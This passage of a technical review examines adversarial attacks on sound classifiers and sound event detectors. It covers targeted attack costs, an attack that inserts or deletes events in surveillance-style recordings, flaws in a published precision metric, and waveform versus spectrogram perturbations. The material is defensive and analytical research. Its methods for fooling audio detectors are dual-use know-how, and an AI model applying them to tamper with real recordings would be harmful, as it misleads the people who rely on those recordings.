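The figure of 1.5 assumes that gun shot also beats dog bark once it has caught up with siren. It does if the two weight differences are at right angles, because moving towards gun shot leaves the gap between siren and dog bark unchanged. If they point in similar directions, the same move also raises dog bark's score. At an angle of 37 degrees, the attacker needs 1.9 instead of 1.5. If the two differences are identical, dog bark stays 2 points ahead of gun shot under any perturbation, so the attack can't succeed.

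The argument also limits how far apart the two success rates can be. Suppose that for 90% of the clips a classifier labels correctly, some perturbation within a fixed size limit fools it. Then at most 90% of the clips can be pushed to any one target label. Each vulnerable clip has at least one reachable wrong label out of nine, so the average success rate over all nine targets can be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

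An attack can appear to break these rules because its search may miss the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. If a targeted attack finds a smaller perturbation than an untargeted attack on the same clip, the untargeted search failed to find the smallest one.

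Testers can deliberately choose the slower method. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applied it to a defended image classifier that extracts features from a picture and picks the class with the closest reference vector. The attack pulled the features towards each class's reference vector in turn and reduced the classifier's accuracy to under 0.5%, with changes of at most 0.031 per pixel. The same procedure on ESC-50 would take 49 searches per clip, one for each wrong label.

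The gap in success rates also depends on how well the attack searches. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' tests on UrbanSound8K, FGSM's fooling rate was 3.7 times its targeted success rate. The ratio was 1.7 for ten steps of PGD, and the two rates were nearly equal for the Carlini–Wagner attack. A chosen label can still be harder to force when the rates are equal, because an attack with no stated cap on perturbation size can compensate with a louder perturbation. The difference then appears in the SNR instead of the success rate.

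### How large is the extra cost?

The most systematic measurements come from image classifiers. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled three image datasets to four sizes and trained 16 classifiers on each dataset at each size. For the most robust classifier in each group of 16, they measured how large a perturbation, in mean squared error, an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. The targeted tests excluded images that belonged to the target class or that the classifier already assigned to it.

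Squared error corresponds to power in audio, so 10 times the logarithm of the ratio gives the extra cost in decibels. The ranges below cover the three collections:

| Picture size | Values per picture | Extra cost, average target | Extra cost, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 5.4–5.8 dB | 7.4–8.1 dB |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 3.6–5.2 dB | 5.3–7.0 dB |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 3.4–4.7 dB | 4.7–6.2 dB |
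| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 3.5–5.9 dB | 5.0–8.1 dB |

The extra perturbation needed to force a chosen label mostly shrinks as the images get larger, but rises at the largest size. That rise comes mainly from one dataset, where the perturbations were so small that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the ratios sensitive to numerical error. In two of the three datasets, the most robust classifier also changed from one size to another, which makes the sizes harder to compare. In the third, a set of food images, the same kind of network was the most robust at every size, and the average extra perturbation fell steadily from 5.5 to 4.2 dB.

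These figures may be slightly too high. The researchers tuned the step size to find the smallest untargeted perturbations but kept it fixed for the targeted attacks, so the targeted search may have been less thorough.

A five-second clip of 220,500 samples has about as many values as a 256 × 256 colour picture. If sound classifiers behaved like these image classifiers, an average target would require an extra 3 to 5 dB of perturbation. That assumption is doubtful, because a recording and a photograph have little in common beyond the number of values.

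Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a theorem that predicts a shrinking cost. Suppose that every class takes up at least a share V₀ of the space of possible inputs, with each value between 0 and 1. Reaching a chosen class then adds at most about

√( ln(1/V₀) / π )

to the Euclidean length that the theorem allows for an untargeted attack. This term doesn't depend on the number of input values. The untargeted length grows with the square root of that number if the average change per value stays the same, so the extra term matters less and less.

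For sound, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With ten equal classes, V₀ is 0.1 and the extra length is 0.86, or 1.7 on a waveform that runs from −1 to 1. Spread over 220,500 samples, that gives an RMS of 0.0036, 29 dB below a clip with an RMS of 0.1. Successful perturbations in Subramanian and colleagues' untargeted tests averaged about 50 dB below the recording, so the extra length the theorem allows for a targeted attack is more than ten times the length of a typical untargeted perturbation in those tests.

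The theorem's assumptions are also doubtful. Nearly all possible waveforms sound like loud white noise, because that is the result when every sample takes a random value between −1 and 1. A classifier may well give nearly all of these waveforms one or two labels, leaving almost none of the space for "dog bark". The theorem also needs the examples of each class to be spread fairly evenly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this for their pictures and found the classes packed into tiny regions, so tightly that the related guarantee for untargeted attacks is meaningless.

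### The choice of target

Whether a targeted attack on a given clip succeeds can depend on which target label is chosen. Suppose a clip has nine possible targets at distances of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, and the attack can reach any target up to 1.0 away. The attack succeeds for the nearest target and fails for the farthest. A target drawn at random gives a one-in-three chance of success, and averaging over all nine targets gives a success rate of 33%.

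Carlini and Wagner measured this spread on three image datasets. They compared the easiest wrong class for each picture, a random one and the hardest one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they looked for the easiest and hardest among 100 random classes, so the full spread is probably wider. None of the attacks had a fixed size limit:

| Dataset | Target | FGSM success | BIM success | Carlini–Wagner mean length |
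|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | Easiest | 100% | 100% | 1.36 |
| | Random | 42% | 100% | 1.76 (+2.2 dB) |
| | Hardest | 0% | 100% | 2.60 (+5.6 dB) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Easiest | 99% | 100% | 0.17 |
| | Random | 51% | 100% | 0.33 (+5.8 dB) |
| | Hardest | 1% | 100% | 0.51 (+9.5 dB) |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Easiest | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |
| | Random | 2% | 99% | 0.96 (+9.5 dB) |
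| | Hardest | 0% | 98% | 2.22 (+16.8 dB) |

The success rate of FGSM, a one-step attack, fell from 100% to 2% on ImageNet when the target changed from the easiest class to a random one, even though a small perturbation that produced the random class existed for every picture. The success rate of BIM, the iterative version, barely dropped. A one-step attack's low targeted success rate is therefore very weak evidence that the target is hard to reach.

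The CIFAR-10 gap is somewhat inflated because the classifier was right on only 80% of pictures. A picture it already mislabels needs no change, which lowers the average change for the easiest class. On ImageNet, the researchers used only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly.

The least likely class, which Kurakin and colleagues targeted, isn't necessarily the farthest. In the siren example, gun shot has the lowest score, but if its weight difference had length 8 instead of 2, it would be 3/8, or 0.375, away, closer than dog bark. This is why DeepFool divides each score gap by the length of the gradient difference.

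A breakdown by target class is more informative than any of these summaries. Abdoli and colleagues report results for each of UrbanSound8K's ten classes as the target, but their perturbations have to work on many clips at once.

Mean perturbation sizes usually leave out failed attacks. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that, for images, these attacks have no distortion to report. Leaving them out can skew the means enough to make the hardest targets look the easiest. In Carlini and Wagner's trials on handwritten digits, an attack with a margin loss computed on probabilities reached the easiest class on 80% of images at a mean perturbation length of 4.55, a random class on 44% at 3.22, and the hardest class on 18% at 2.93.

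### Turning a cello into a snare drum

In their targeted experiment, Subramanian and colleagues tested whether it is easier to change a recording's label to that of a similar sound. They took six recordings each of bass drum, snare drum, cello, violin, clarinet and oboe, and used L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack to push each recording towards each of the other five labels. If similarity between instruments affects the classifiers roughly as it affects people, getting a cello classified as a violin should take a quieter perturbation than getting it classified as a snare drum.

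Targeted attacks succeeded much less often than the same study's untargeted DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks, and Carlini–Wagner did better than L-BFGS. The study plots the results by instrument pair and gives no overall percentage, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A second paper from the same year, *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019), seems to describe a smaller drop. It reused the successful examples and reports only slightly fewer of them than the maximum of 180 per network for a targeted attack.

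Acoustic similarity between the original and target instruments made no clear difference to how hard the label was to force. With L-BFGS, the perturbation that turned a cello into a violin averaged an SNR of 57.0 dB, compared with 56.0 dB for a snare drum, so the similar instrument was easier by only 1 dB. For the clarinet, the oboe (57.6 dB) was slightly harder than the snare drum (57.8 dB).

The original recording mattered far more than the target. The L-BFGS figures range from 51.3 dB for the snare drum to 60.6 dB for the bass drum when averaged by original instrument, but vary by only about 2 dB when averaged by target. A short hit followed by silence has a low average loudness, which could explain the snare drum's low figure but not the bass drum's high one. With six recordings per instrument, one or two unusual files could account for much of either result.

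The experiment fairly tests whether similar sounds are easier to swap, but it is small and includes no environmental sounds. It is too early to assume that making a classifier label a siren as a car horn is as hard as making it label the siren as rain.

### SNRs too high to be true

The targeted Carlini–Wagner results in the same experiment are strange. Their average SNRs range from 93.0 to 109.1 dB, compared with 50.1 to 61.7 dB for L-BFGS and about 46 to 56 dB for the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack. Taken at face value, forcing a chosen label took a perturbation hundreds of times smaller than the smallest the same attack found for any wrong label. The recordings differ between the two experiments, but not enough to explain this gap.

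Such perturbations would also be too small to store in an ordinary 16-bit audio file. The format rounds each sample to one of 65,536 values, which adds noise about 98 dB below the loudest possible sine wave. For a clip with an RMS of 0.1, that noise is only 81 dB below the recording. A perturbation 103 dB below the same recording has an RMS of about one fortieth of the gap between neighbouring values, so saving the attacked clip would round almost every sample back to its original value. The perturbation could exist in the computer's memory, where audio usually has higher precision, but not in an uploaded 16-bit file.

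Carlini and Wagner faced the same problem with images. They rounded every pixel to one of the 256 permitted values before counting an attack as successful. If rounding weakened the attack, they adjusted individual pixels to repair it. A study of sound could do the same with 16-bit samples.

The most likely explanation is that the figures are doubled. The 30 Carlini–Wagner averages in the first paper have a mean of 102.7 dB, half of which is 51.3 dB. The second paper by Subramanian and colleagues, which uses the same attacked recordings, reports 50.49 dB for this attack. The two papers agree almost exactly for L-BFGS, at 56.2 and 56.25 dB. Multiplying the logarithm of a power ratio by 20 instead of 10 would double the figures, but the first paper gives no SNR formula to confirm this.

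In the second paper, 36% of the targeted Carlini–Wagner examples and 32% of the L-BFGS ones kept the attacker's label after the researchers added white noise at an SNR of 40 dB. If the Carlini–Wagner perturbations had been more than 100 times smaller than the L-BFGS ones, they would probably not have survived the noise equally well.

The corrected figure reverses the first paper's conclusion that Carlini–Wagner needed less perturbation than L-BFGS. Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were almost twice as large, at 50.5 dB against 56.3 dB for L-BFGS. L-BFGS also failed more often, and if its failures were on difficult recordings, its average looks better than it should.

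The corrected figures for targeted and untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks are close, at 50.5 and 51.3 dB, but this isn't good evidence that forcing a chosen label is less than 1 dB harder. The untargeted average covers 246 recordings from 41 classes, nearly all of them attacked successfully, while the targeted average covers successful attacks on six instruments. The targeted attack also stopped at a higher confidence, giving the new label an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the untargeted attack. A fair test would run both attacks on the same recordings, stop them at the same confidence, and compare the distances clip by clip, counting each failure as a distance above the limit.

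### One event among several

A surveillance recording can contain footsteps, a car and a voice at once. A sound event detector divides the recording into short time frames and decides, for each frame and each class, whether that sound is present. Its output is a grid of yes-or-no cells instead of a single label. An attacker's target is therefore one event in one stretch of time, for example deleting *door open* between seconds 4 and 7. The other cells should stay unchanged, because an unexpected detection, such as a vacuum cleaner in a car park, might make an operator suspicious.

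*Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth* (by Su, Jin and colleagues) presents an attack for this purpose. Mirage inserts an event that didn't happen, and Mute deletes one that did. The attack changes the waveform only during the chosen stretch of time, and it minimises a sum of two losses:

adversarial loss + λ · preservation loss

Let p be the probability that the detector assigns to a cell. For each cell in the target region, the adversarial loss is −log p if the attacker wants the event present and −log(1 − p) if the attacker wants it absent. For an insertion, the loss falls from 2.3 at p = 0.1 to 0.1 at p = 0.9. The preservation loss has the same form but covers the other cells and uses the detector's original output as the desired output. If the detector originally detected speech in a cell, the loss grows as the probability of speech falls.

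The preservation loss is necessary because the perturbation can change outputs other than the one the attacker targets. The detector also predicts every other class within the chosen three seconds, and those predictions can change. It also uses surrounding sound as context, so its predictions can change for seconds that the attacker did not modify.

The weight λ controls the trade-off between success rate and unintended edits. The researchers tried eight values and found that a higher success rate generally came with more unintended edits. They chose λ = 10 for a convolutional recurrent network (CRNN) that won a 2017 challenge, and λ = 50 for ATST-SED, a newer transformer. They limited the change to any sample to 0.02 for the CRNN and 0.05 for ATST-SED.

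The main experiment edited three seconds of one event in each of 1,000 test clips. The comparison includes three other attacks. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognition, adapted here to change the whole recording. FAAG changes only part of the recording, and ARO was built to produce perturbations that also work on other models. The success rate is the share of target cells that ended up as the attacker wanted, and the unintended-edit rate is the share of all other cells that changed:

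| Detector | Attack | Success rate | Unintended-edit rate | SNR | Editing Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | C&W | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB | 87.84% |
| | FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB | 97.45% |
| | ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 10.00 dB | 85.59% |
| | Mirage and Mute | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB | 94.56% |
| ATST-SED | C&W | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB | 96.51% |
| | FAAG | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB | 98.03% |
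| | ARO | 99.20% | 3.55% | 7.28 dB | 96.53% |
| | Mirage and Mute | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB | 99.11% |

On ATST-SED, Mirage and Mute's success rate was about seven points lower than C&W's, but it changed less than a fifth as many unintended cells. FAAG changed slightly fewer, but it reached only half of its target cells. Mirage and Mute did less well on the CRNN, where its success rate was five points higher than FAAG's but it changed more than twice as many unintended cells. Simple countermeasures such as downsampling the audio also lowered its success rate.

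The paper suggests that the CRNN is harder to attack because it combines several models. But the attack on it was limited to 0.02 per sample instead of 0.05, which is 8 dB lower, and used recordings from another dataset. Either difference could explain the lower success rate.

SNR measured over a whole clip understates how loud a perturbation is when the attack changes only part of the recording. A perturbation that lasts 3 seconds of a 25-second clip has an SNR 9.2 dB higher than an equally loud one that lasts throughout. Mirage and Mute's SNR on the CRNN is 7.2 dB higher than C&W's, so during its three seconds the perturbation was about 2 dB louder than C&W's average. By the same calculation, it was about 1 dB louder on ATST-SED, which uses 10-second clips. *SirenAttack* cites a music-industry rule that noise needs an SNR of at least 20 dB to be imperceptible, but within the edited stretch,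 Mirage and Mute's perturbations would typically be only about 11 dB below the clip's average level for the CRNN and 8 dB below it for ATST-SED.

### When doing nothing scores 98%

The last column of the table, Editing Precision, is the paper's summary of success and restraint:

Editing Precision = (successful edits + untouched other cells) / all cells

The score's formula is plain accuracy, although the paper describes it as inspired by the F1 score. Accuracy is a poor measure when nearly all the cells are supposed to stay the same.

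The target region covers only 2% of the grid for the CRNN (3 of 25 seconds and one of six classes) and 3% for ATST-SED (3 of 10 seconds and one of ten classes). DCASE, which ran the 2017 challenge, lists the six classes on the page for its street recordings, and Inria's *DESED dataset* page lists the ten household sounds. The results in the table give the same shares. Editing Precision averages the success rate and the share of other cells left unchanged, weighted by the size of each region. Solving for the target region's weight gives about 2% for all four attacks on the CRNN and about 3% for all four on ATST-SED.

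An attacker who leaves the recording untouched makes no successful edits and no unintended ones. Applying the paper's formula to this case gives a score of about 98% on the CRNN and 97% on ATST-SED, though the paper doesn't report these figures. On the CRNN, this score is higher than those of all four attacks, including Mirage and Mute at 94.56%. On ATST-SED, it is higher than those of C&W and ARO, but not FAAG or Mirage and Mute.

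The same problem affects the paper's harder test, which uses three edits of two seconds each. If the edits don't overlap, they cover 4% of the grid for the CRNN and 6% for ATST-SED, so an untouched recording scores 96% and 94%. The Mirage and Mute attack scored 94.97% on the CRNN and 98.84% on ATST-SED.

A count of unintended edits for each successful one describes the attacks better. It follows from the two rates and the size of the target region:

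| Attack | CRNN | ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| FAAG | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| ARO | 7.7 | 1.2 |
| Mirage and Mute | 3.1 | 0.2 |

On the CRNN, the Mirage and Mute attack changed three cells by accident for every cell it changed on purpose. On ATST-SED, it changed one by accident for about every four it changed on purpose.

An attacker who does nothing would get a real F1 score of zero. The F1 score calculated from the same rates is 86% for Mirage and Mute on ATST-SED and between 61% and 63% for the other three attacks. On the CRNN, FAAG scores highest at 55%, followed by Mirage and Mute at 38%. The claim that Mirage and Mute is more precise therefore holds up well on ATST-SED but not on the older CRNN.

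Even the F1 score gives missed targets and accidental edits a fixed relative weight, but attackers will weigh them differently. A burglar hiding the sound of breaking glass may not care about a few spurious footsteps, while someone planting a false event in a recording that people will review needs the rest of the output to look normal. The success rate and the unintended-edit rate therefore need to be read separately. Splitting both by type of edit would also help, because the main results don't separate insertions from deletions, and Ntalampiras found that hiding a gunshot was much harder than causing a false alarm.

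## Does it matter whether the attack changes the waveform or the spectrogram?

An attack on the waveform produces a recording that the attacker can save, upload or play. An attack on the spectrogram produces a grid of numbers that may not match the spectrogram of any recording. Several of the larger environmental sound studies from 2019 and 2020 attacked the spectrogram. They show that the networks are sensitive to small changes in their input, but not necessarily that a sound can fool the networks.

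### What a spectrogram leaves out

At each frequency ω, the Fourier transform compares the samples in a frame with a cosine and a sine. With window weights wₙ, it computes

A = Σ wₙxₙ cos(ωn)

B = Σ wₙxₙ sin(ωn)

The spectrogram keeps only the power, P = A² + B², where A and B are the cosine and sine amplitudes at each frequency. The pairs (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all give a power of 25, so the power doesn't show how the energy divides between cosine and sine. The spectrogram therefore loses the phase, which sets the timing of each frequency. Flipping the sign of every sample in a siren recording changes the waveform but not the spectrogram.

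Overlapping frames further constrain changes to the spectrogram. A common setting uses frames of 2,048 samples that start 512 samples apart, so each frame shares three quarters of its samples with the next. Every 512 new samples produce 1,025 new power values, so the spectrogram has about twice as many cells as the recording has samples. An attacker who raises one cell without changing its neighbours will usually create a spectrogram that no recording could produce. Kereliuk and colleagues pointed this out for music in 2015.

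Mel bands cause the opposite problem because they merge frequencies. A band with a total power of 10 could contain two frequencies with powers of 7 and 3, or 2 and 8, so many different sounds share one mel spectrogram. A slightly altered mel spectrogram may well match some real sound, but the attacker has to fill in the missing detail to find it.

In their 2020 study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues also resized every spectrogram to 128 by 128 pixels and treated it as an 8-bit colour image. With the setting above, five seconds of sound at 22,050 samples per second give 1,025 by 216 cells, so each pixel replaces more than 13 cells. The colour map turns each loudness into a mix of red, green and blue. If an attack changes those three values separately, a pixel can end up with a colour that matches no loudness. The smallest FGSM limit in the study is 0.001, which is less than half a brightness step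 whether the scale runs to 1 or to 255, so rounding would erase a perturbation of that size when the image is saved.

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) call spectrograms and recordings "bijectively convertible" in the later journal version, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*. This means that each determines the other, which is true of a Fourier transform that keeps its phase but not of the images these networks received. Tian and colleagues call exact inversion of spectrogram perturbations intractable.

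### Rebuilding a sound from an altered spectrogram

An attacker needs a phase to turn an altered spectrogram into sound. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems* (2021) describes using either the original recording's phase or an estimate. An attacker who starts from a recording has the original phase, but it fits the original powers. Once the powers change, overlapping frames give different values for the samples they share. The inverse transform averages these values, so the resulting sound has a slightly different spectrogram from the one the attacker designed.

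The usual way to estimate a phase is the Griffin–Lim algorithm, which is widely regarded as the most effective method, according to *Beyond L_p clipping* (2021). It converts the spectrogram to sound with a guessed phase, computes the phase of that sound, combines it with the desired spectrogram, and repeats. A mel spectrogram also needs an approximate inverse of the mel step. These approximations can damage an attack. *WaveGuard* (2021) uses this as a defense, converting speech to a mel spectrogram and back to try to remove the perturbation.

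Kereliuk and colleagues built the correction into the attack:

1. Take a gradient step on the spectrogram and set negative values to zero.
2. Attach the original phase, convert the result to sound, and compute the spectrogram of that sound.
3. If the change is too large, blend the result with the original spectrogram.
4. Repeat until the network is confident enough in the target label, or for at most 100 rounds.

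The blend in step 3 may again not match any sound exactly, but it should be close. With an SNR limit of 15 dB, this attack reduced one music classifier's accuracy from 49% to chance and another's from 63% to 41%.

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, altered the spectrogram first and converted it to sound only at the end. They used 1,000 music tracks in ten genres. On Fourier spectrograms, BIM cut a network's accuracy from about 76% to 12%. They then rebuilt the audio with the original phase and played it to a separate network that takes waveforms:

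| Audio given to the waveform network | Accuracy | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | – |
| Rebuilt from the clean spectrogram | 78.3% | above 90 dB |
| Rebuilt after FGSM | 27.9% | 14.6 dB |
| Rebuilt after BIM | 33.4% | 20.2 dB |

The second row shows that rebuilding the audio did not cause the drop. The study didn't test random noise of the same loudness, so ordinary noise remains a possible explanation. BIM was the stronger attack on the spectrogram network but the weaker one here, where its perturbation was also quieter. This would be expected if loudness accounts for part of the damage. The study doesn't report whether the rebuilt audio still fooled the spectrogram network that the attack was designed for, which would be the most direct test of whether the perturbation survived.

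All four listeners heard differences in the audio pairs, mostly a small background noise. Rebuilding audio from a mel spectrogram gave an SNR of only 8.7 dB even for a clean track, so Koerich and colleagues didn't test mel versions on the waveform network. The attacked mel versions have SNRs of 43 to 44 dB, but these measure the perturbation against audio that the rebuilding had already degraded.

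### Carrying the gradient back to the samples

An attacker can avoid inversion altogether. Computing a spectrogram is a chain of smooth operations, so the attacker can calculate how each sample affects each cell and change the samples directly. For one cell,

∂P/∂xₙ = 2wₙ(A cos(ωn) + B sin(ωn))

A mel band adds powers with fixed weights, E = Σ m_f P_f, and the logarithm divides by the total:

∂(log E)/∂xₙ = (1/E) Σ m_f ∂P_f/∂xₙ

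The network's ordinary backward pass gives ∂J/∂(log E), the effect of each cell on the loss. Multiplying this by the derivative of log E with respect to sample n, then summing over all bands and frames, gives the gradient for that sample. Tian and colleagues write the same chain rule for a whole recording. Phase needs no separate handling, because A and B come from the actual recording and every step of the attack ends with a real waveform.

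The logarithm makes the spectrogram more sensitive to changes in quiet passages. A given change to the samples moves log E about ten times as much where the sound is ten times quieter, which may be why some attacks add noise to near-silence. In exact digital silence, A, B and the gradient are all zero, but PGD avoids this problem by starting from a random perturbation.

An attacker can calculate gradients through MFCCs, wavelet spectrograms and image resizing. But rounding to 8 bits has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation.

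*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* put a differentiable spectrogram module in front of its network and perturbed the waveform samples. At the stronger settings, accuracy fell from 83.5% to between 2% and 13%. White noise at an SNR of about 42 dB, similar to that of the study's targeted attacks, left accuracy at 79%, so noise alone explains little of the drop. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the same kind of module. Their codec attack also avoids invalid spectrograms, because the codec's decoder always outputs a waveform.

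### Which studies changed what

| Study | Sounds | What the attack changed |
|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019 | Environmental | Spectrogram |
| Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2020 | Environmental | Spectrogram image |
| *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* | Birds | Log-mel spectrogram |
| Koerich and colleagues | Music | Spectrogram, then rebuilt as sound |
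| Subramanian and colleagues | Environmental and instruments | Waveform, apparently |
| *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* | Instruments | Waveform |
| Tian and colleagues | Environmental | Waveform |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Environmental and others | Waveform, or codec code |

Subramanian and colleagues appear to have changed the waveform when they attacked their four mel-spectrogram networks, because they define the input as a list of samples between −1 and 1 and describe the results as audio files. They don't explain how gradients reached those samples. Their fifth network takes the waveform as input, so the attack on it certainly changed the waveform.

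If the limit on an attack's size is measured on the spectrogram, an attacker who can change every cell freely can make any change that an attacker who edits the waveform can, and others too. At least as many recordings are therefore vulnerable to spectrogram attacks as to waveform attacks within the same limit. This may not hold when the limit is measured on the waveform, because a faint change to the samples can greatly change a quiet cell.

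Spectrogram attacks are still reasonable for adversarial training or for studying what a network responds to. A real attacker who can tamper with the data between the spectrogram step and the network could also use them.

### ResNet-18 on four kinds of spectrogram

Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, separately on MFCC, Fourier and wavelet images from UrbanSound8K and both ESC sets. They varied the sampling rate or frame length, which made 27 networks, and the 2022 version adds nine trained on mel spectrograms. The random splits described earlier probably inflated the accuracies:

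| Input | ESC-10 accuracy | ESC-50 accuracy | UrbanSound8K accuracy | Average attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 70–73% | 67–70% | 69–71% | 0.947 |
| Mel | 77–85% | 80–84% | 86–90% | 0.946 |
| Fourier | 81–85% | 82–84% | 91–92% | 0.964 |
| Wavelet | 82–86% | 80–86% | 92–95% | 0.930 |

The last column averages the "AUC" scores for six attacks: FGSM, two versions of BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner. These scores may not be fooling rates. The 2022 version describes the score as the share of attacked images that the network still labels correctly, but labels it a fooling rate in its tables.

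The number of gradient computations varied much more. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was:

| Input | ESC-10 | ESC-50 | UrbanSound8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 1,149–1,471 | 2,318–2,744 | 2,791–3,805 |
| Mel | 1,646–2,011 | 2,119–2,675 | 2,758–3,521 |
| Fourier | 1,415–2,008 | 1,995–2,412 | 2,569–3,342 |
| Wavelet | 4,205–4,439 | 3,981–4,575 | 4,684–4,879 |

Attacking wavelet networks took about three times as many gradient computations as attacking MFCC networks on ESC-10, and about one and a half times as many on UrbanSound8K. This slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The gradient count is also a poor guide to how loud the perturbation has to be, and the study gives perturbation sizes only for a single dog bark.

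### Are more accurate networks easier to fool?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that they are. The scores follow this rule closely among networks with the same input type and dataset. When the six scores for each network are averaged, the more accurate network has the higher score in 38 of the 39 pairs. The rule holds even for two MFCC networks on ESC-10 with accuracies of 72.15% and 72.06%, a gap far too small to measure on at most 600 test clips.

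This regularity could come from how the score is calculated. The score may be the area under an ROC curve that compares the probability of the correct label before and after the attack. If so, a more accurate network would tend to score higher even if the attack worked equally well on every network, because it starts with higher probabilities for the correct label. The two versions of the paper don't define the score precisely enough to check this.

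The rule fails when the type of input changes. Wavelet networks are the most accurate overall, yet they have the lowest attack scores and need the most gradients. The differences in score are small, with only 1.7 points between MFCC and wavelet networks. Another table in the same study gives wavelet networks of the same kind average scores of 95.4 to 96.1 out of 100, which are 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than the six-attack averages for the closest matching networks.

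However, attacks on more accurate networks often need more gradient computations. Using 13 MFCCs instead of 20 or more lowered accuracy by 14% and reduced the number of gradient computations needed. Turning off a normalisation step lowered accuracy by 7% and the number of gradient computations by 8.5%. In the 2022 comparison of seven network designs, ResNet-18 was the most accurate and had the highest attack score, but attacking it also took the most gradient computations.

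The attack budgets weaken the claim further. FGSM and BIM had no cap on perturbation size, and Carlini–Wagner could run for up to 5,000 iterations per search step, so nearly every network ended up with a score above 0.9, and the remaining differences may partly reflect the tuning. The sizes of successful perturbations would be better evidence. In Subramanian and colleagues' results, fooling the most accurate of five networks required the quietest perturbations and fooling the second most accurate required the loudest, so there is no clear trend between accuracy and perturbation size.

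The choice of colours had a larger effect than any of this. In the 2022 version, Esmaeilpour and colleagues coded the images by hue, saturation and brightness instead of red, green and blue. Attack scores fell to 0.61–0.88 and accuracy to 61–80%. The recordings were the same, so the scores must depend partly on the image format. An attack on the waveform, with its size limit set on the audio samples, would show whether networks trained on the recoloured images are really harder to fool.

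### Are waveform networks harder to fool?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked several networks that take waveforms and reduced their performance by only 30% on average. Multiplying the attacked recordings by a small random number restored the correct labels. They concluded that waveform attacks, unlike spectrogram attacks, can't withstand any further change.

In 2019, by contrast, Subramanian and colleagues fooled their waveform network on all 246 recordings with DeepFool and on 98% with Carlini–Wagner. In 2025, Tian and colleagues fooled a waveform version of ResNet-18 on 96% of UrbanSound8K clips, using only ten steps and changing each audio sample by at most 0.01.

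A weak attack is the most likely explanation for the 30%. Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't say which algorithms they used on the waveform networks, what limits they set, or how many steps they ran. The choice of algorithm alone can make a large difference. On Bhattacharya and colleagues' UrbanSound8K network, FGSM had a fooling rate of 45% and Carlini–Wagner 95%. Loudness may also have contributed, since Subramanian and colleagues needed perturbations three to five times as large to fool their waveform network as to fool its mel counterpart. If Esmaeilpour and colleagues kept their waveform perturbations very quiet, many attacks would have failed for that reason.

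The same explanation fits how easily the attacker's label is lost. When an attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, a further change to the recording can often push it back across. On Subramanian and colleagues' waveform network, DeepFool left the new label with an average probability of 0.52 and the original with 0.31. Carlini–Wagner left a much wider margin, with averages of 0.89 and 0.02. In a follow-up by the same group, about a third of targeted examples kept the attacker's label after the researchers added white noise, so further changes don't always remove it.

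It is still unclear whether waveform networks are somewhat more robust than spectrogram networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that they might be, based on one pair of networks, but Tian and colleagues' results point slightly the other way. With the same limit and number of steps, their attack succeeded on 96.0% of clips for the waveform ResNet-18 and 88.6% for the mel version. The gap nearly disappeared, with rates of 96.4% and 96.6%, when they attacked both networks together and used a different form of momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

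## Can one fixed perturbation fool a classifier on most recordings?

One fixed signal can change a sound classifier's label on most recordings, including recordings the attacker didn't use to compute the signal. In the main tests on UrbanSound8K, the better of two methods changed 83% to 92% of the labels given by five waveform networks. However, listeners could hear the added noise, and the published signal-to-noise ratios probably understate its loudness.

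A universal perturbation is a single fixed signal that fools a classifier on most recordings it is added to. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each clip, so the attacker needs the whole clip first. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation once, in advance, and add it to new sounds as they occur.

Abdoli and colleagues define it by two conditions, which they take from research on images:

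‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The attacker adds the same perturbation v to every recording x. The size of v, in whichever norm the attacker chooses, must not exceed the limit ξ. The perturbation must also change the label on at least a share 1 − δ of recordings, so δ = 0.1 means a fooling rate of at least 90%. For a targeted attack, the condition on the label becomes k(x + v) = t, where k is the classifier and t is the target label.

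### Why one signal can work at all

For a linear classifier, every perturbation is universal in its effect on the score:

f(x + v) = f(x) + w · v

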